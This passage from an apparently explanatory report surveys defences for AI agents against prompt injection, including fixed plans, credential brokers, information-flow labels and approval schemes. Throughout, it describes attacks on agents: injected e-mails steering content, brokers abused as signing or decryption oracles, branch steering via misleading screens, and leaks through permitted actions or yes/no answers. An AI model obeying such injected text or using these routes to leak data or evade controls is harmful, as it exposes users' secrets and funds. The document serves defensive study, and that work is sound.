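Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including a mail and calendar assistant much like the one in the office example. They think that fixing the plan in advance would make such an assistant only slightly less useful, since strangers' mail should rarely determine which actions it takes. But they warn that a fixed plan does not protect the content of the actions. If the user asks the assistant to reply to an attacker's e-mail with the requested information, the e-mail can still influence what the assistant looks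 up and what it writes. A harmless-looking plan can also be dangerous if its tools are too general. An assistant whose plan only allows finding and moving files could still move a sensitive file to a public folder.

### Keys that the model can use but not read

If an agent's context window contains a password or an API key, an injected instruction may lead the agent to send it to an attacker, who can then use it without the agent. A credential broker prevents this by holding the key in a separate program. The model's tool call names an operation, such as fetching this month's invoices from the accounting service. The broker checks the call, sends the request to the service with the key added, and returns the result. It should remove any copy of the key from the result, because some services repeat part of a request in their error messages.

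The attacker then can't steal the key from the context window, and the company can cut off a misled agent without replacing the key. But while the agent is connected, the attacker may still be able to use the key through it. A broker that decrypts whatever the model submits is a decryption oracle, like the diary application that showed Alice's entry to Mallory. A broker that signs every message the model submits lets an attacker obtain valid signatures without the signing key.

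Signing services are valuable targets for this reason. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) describes an October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The attackers compromised a developer's computer, then used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers and eventually the service that signs for the exchange's online wallets. They used that service to authorise 50 delegations, which hand control of a wallet to other code.

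A broker is safer if it accepts only narrow requests, such as a request to pay a particular invoice, than if it signs any message. It can look up the payee and the amount in the company's records and write the payment message itself. The model then chooses only which invoice to pay, and the broker can check that someone has approved that invoice. For decryption, context binding stops Mallory, but not a stranger whose e-mail misleads Alice's own assistant. Alice is allowed to decrypt the entry, so the broker will return the decrypted text, and another rule, such as FIDES's list of readers, has to control where that text goes next.

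### Is the lost usefulness worth it?

Designs that fix the plan in advance work worst when an agent has to react to what it sees. Operating a computer screen is an extreme case, since a window may open in the wrong place or a website may show an unexpected notice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this work by having the model write a plan with many alternative branches, about 40 on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. That is still a large loss, though the system did better than one might expect given that its planner never sees the screen.

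Less restrictive rules can block attacks while rejecting fewer ordinary workflows. Hegelich and colleagues tested a simple lock for coding agents that classed data only as tainted or clean. It rejected 10 of 12 ordinary workflows that began with a reported issue. Their own system, which distinguishes four levels of trust and two of sensitivity, rejected none of the 12 and blocked all 12 attack sequences. However, the researchers wrote these tests themselves, and the sample is small. A system that wrongly rejected 22% of ordinary workflows would still have about a one in 20 chance of rejecting none of the 12.

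A stronger objection is that newer models resist most known attacks without these designs. No attack tested in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. *INFUSE* (2026) tested defences for agents that run shell commands and found that a simplified control based on CaMeL's principle barely changed the attack success rate. Another control, Progent, reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. Of the defences that *INFUSE* added to its main tests, only a specially trained model measurably improved security.

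These results weaken the case for using such designs everywhere. But *INFUSE* tested its own adaptations, and shell commands are hard to govern because one command can do many different things. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also warns that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers in large tests have beaten every leading model examined. For an agent that can pay invoices, losing some tasks to a strict policy may still do less harm than a single successful attack.

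### Who writes the rules and approves the exceptions?

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain its policies. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that did not rely on more AI, but he was nervous about leaving the policies to ordinary users. He has worked in application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's cloud permission system hard to understand.

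Assigning the labels also takes work, and even a correct policy fails if the labels are wrong. For example, FIDES can infer an e-mail's readers from its addresses, but the recipients may have shared it more widely. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose SEAgent's labels and people correct them. Both of SEAgent's false alarms on API-Bank occurred after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled unverified. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker's text would then pass as trusted.

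CaMeLoT uses software to check a plan against the policies before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the software returns the sequence of steps at fault so that the model can write a better one. It also supports rules about a whole task, such as requiring an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer. It covered 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies that Nikolaou and colleagues compared. The others depended on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

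Developers can now get part of this ready-made. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The toolkit automatically attaches the labels and carries them through tool calls. According to the announcement, most agents in production still relied on a defensive instruction or a hand-written list of permitted items. The release shows that Microsoft considers the design ready for use, but the announcement contains no evidence that many companies have adopted it.

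When a policy blocks a legitimate action, someone has to approve an exception, and frequent requests can again lead people to approve them mechanically. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* explains that developers use people as a safeguard because models make mistakes and can be steered by attackers. It recommends information-flow control to let agents do more on their own.

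*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner, Prudentia, designed to send the user fewer requests. Prudentia has access to the policies and the label of its own context, so it can avoid plans that would break a rule unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving an action. If the user confirms that an address is Bob's, the agent can use it in later steps without asking again. SEAgent lets users permanently exempt a whole pattern of actions, which avoids more questions but is riskier because a later attack that follows the same pattern will also get through.

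Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user may approve an ordinary-looking draft in which an attacker has made the assistant hide private data. A label can help because it lets the software show that the draft depends on a confidential file, even if the user can't see the file's contents in it.

### Leaks through permitted outputs

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means it stops confidential data from flowing directly into places an attacker can see. This guarantee does not cover data that an agent reveals through its choice of actions. Suppose an assistant checks a confidential file for a planned merger and contacts an outside lawyer only if it finds one. The message may contain nothing from the file, but anyone who sees that the assistant sent it can guess that a merger is planned.

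A stricter rule, called non-interference, would prevent this. Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading anything confidential. Their proof also does not cover side channels such as response time and packet length, so FIDES would not have stopped Whisper Leak.

Plans with branches have a related weakness. In the adapted CaMeL, a misleading web page can cause the model that reads the screen to report something false, and the program then takes a branch that suits the attacker. The planner wrote that branch, so the action counts as part of the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and found ways around two possible checks. Policies on tool calls help little because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

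FIDES's yes-or-no answers are also a small, deliberate opening, because enough of them together can reveal a secret such as the door code. FIDES labels each answer with its type, and combining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label:

bool ⊔ bool = bool

The label therefore shows that each answer was small, but not how many answers the planner has received. An agent that checks confidential records for outsiders would need a separate count of answers and a limit on the total.
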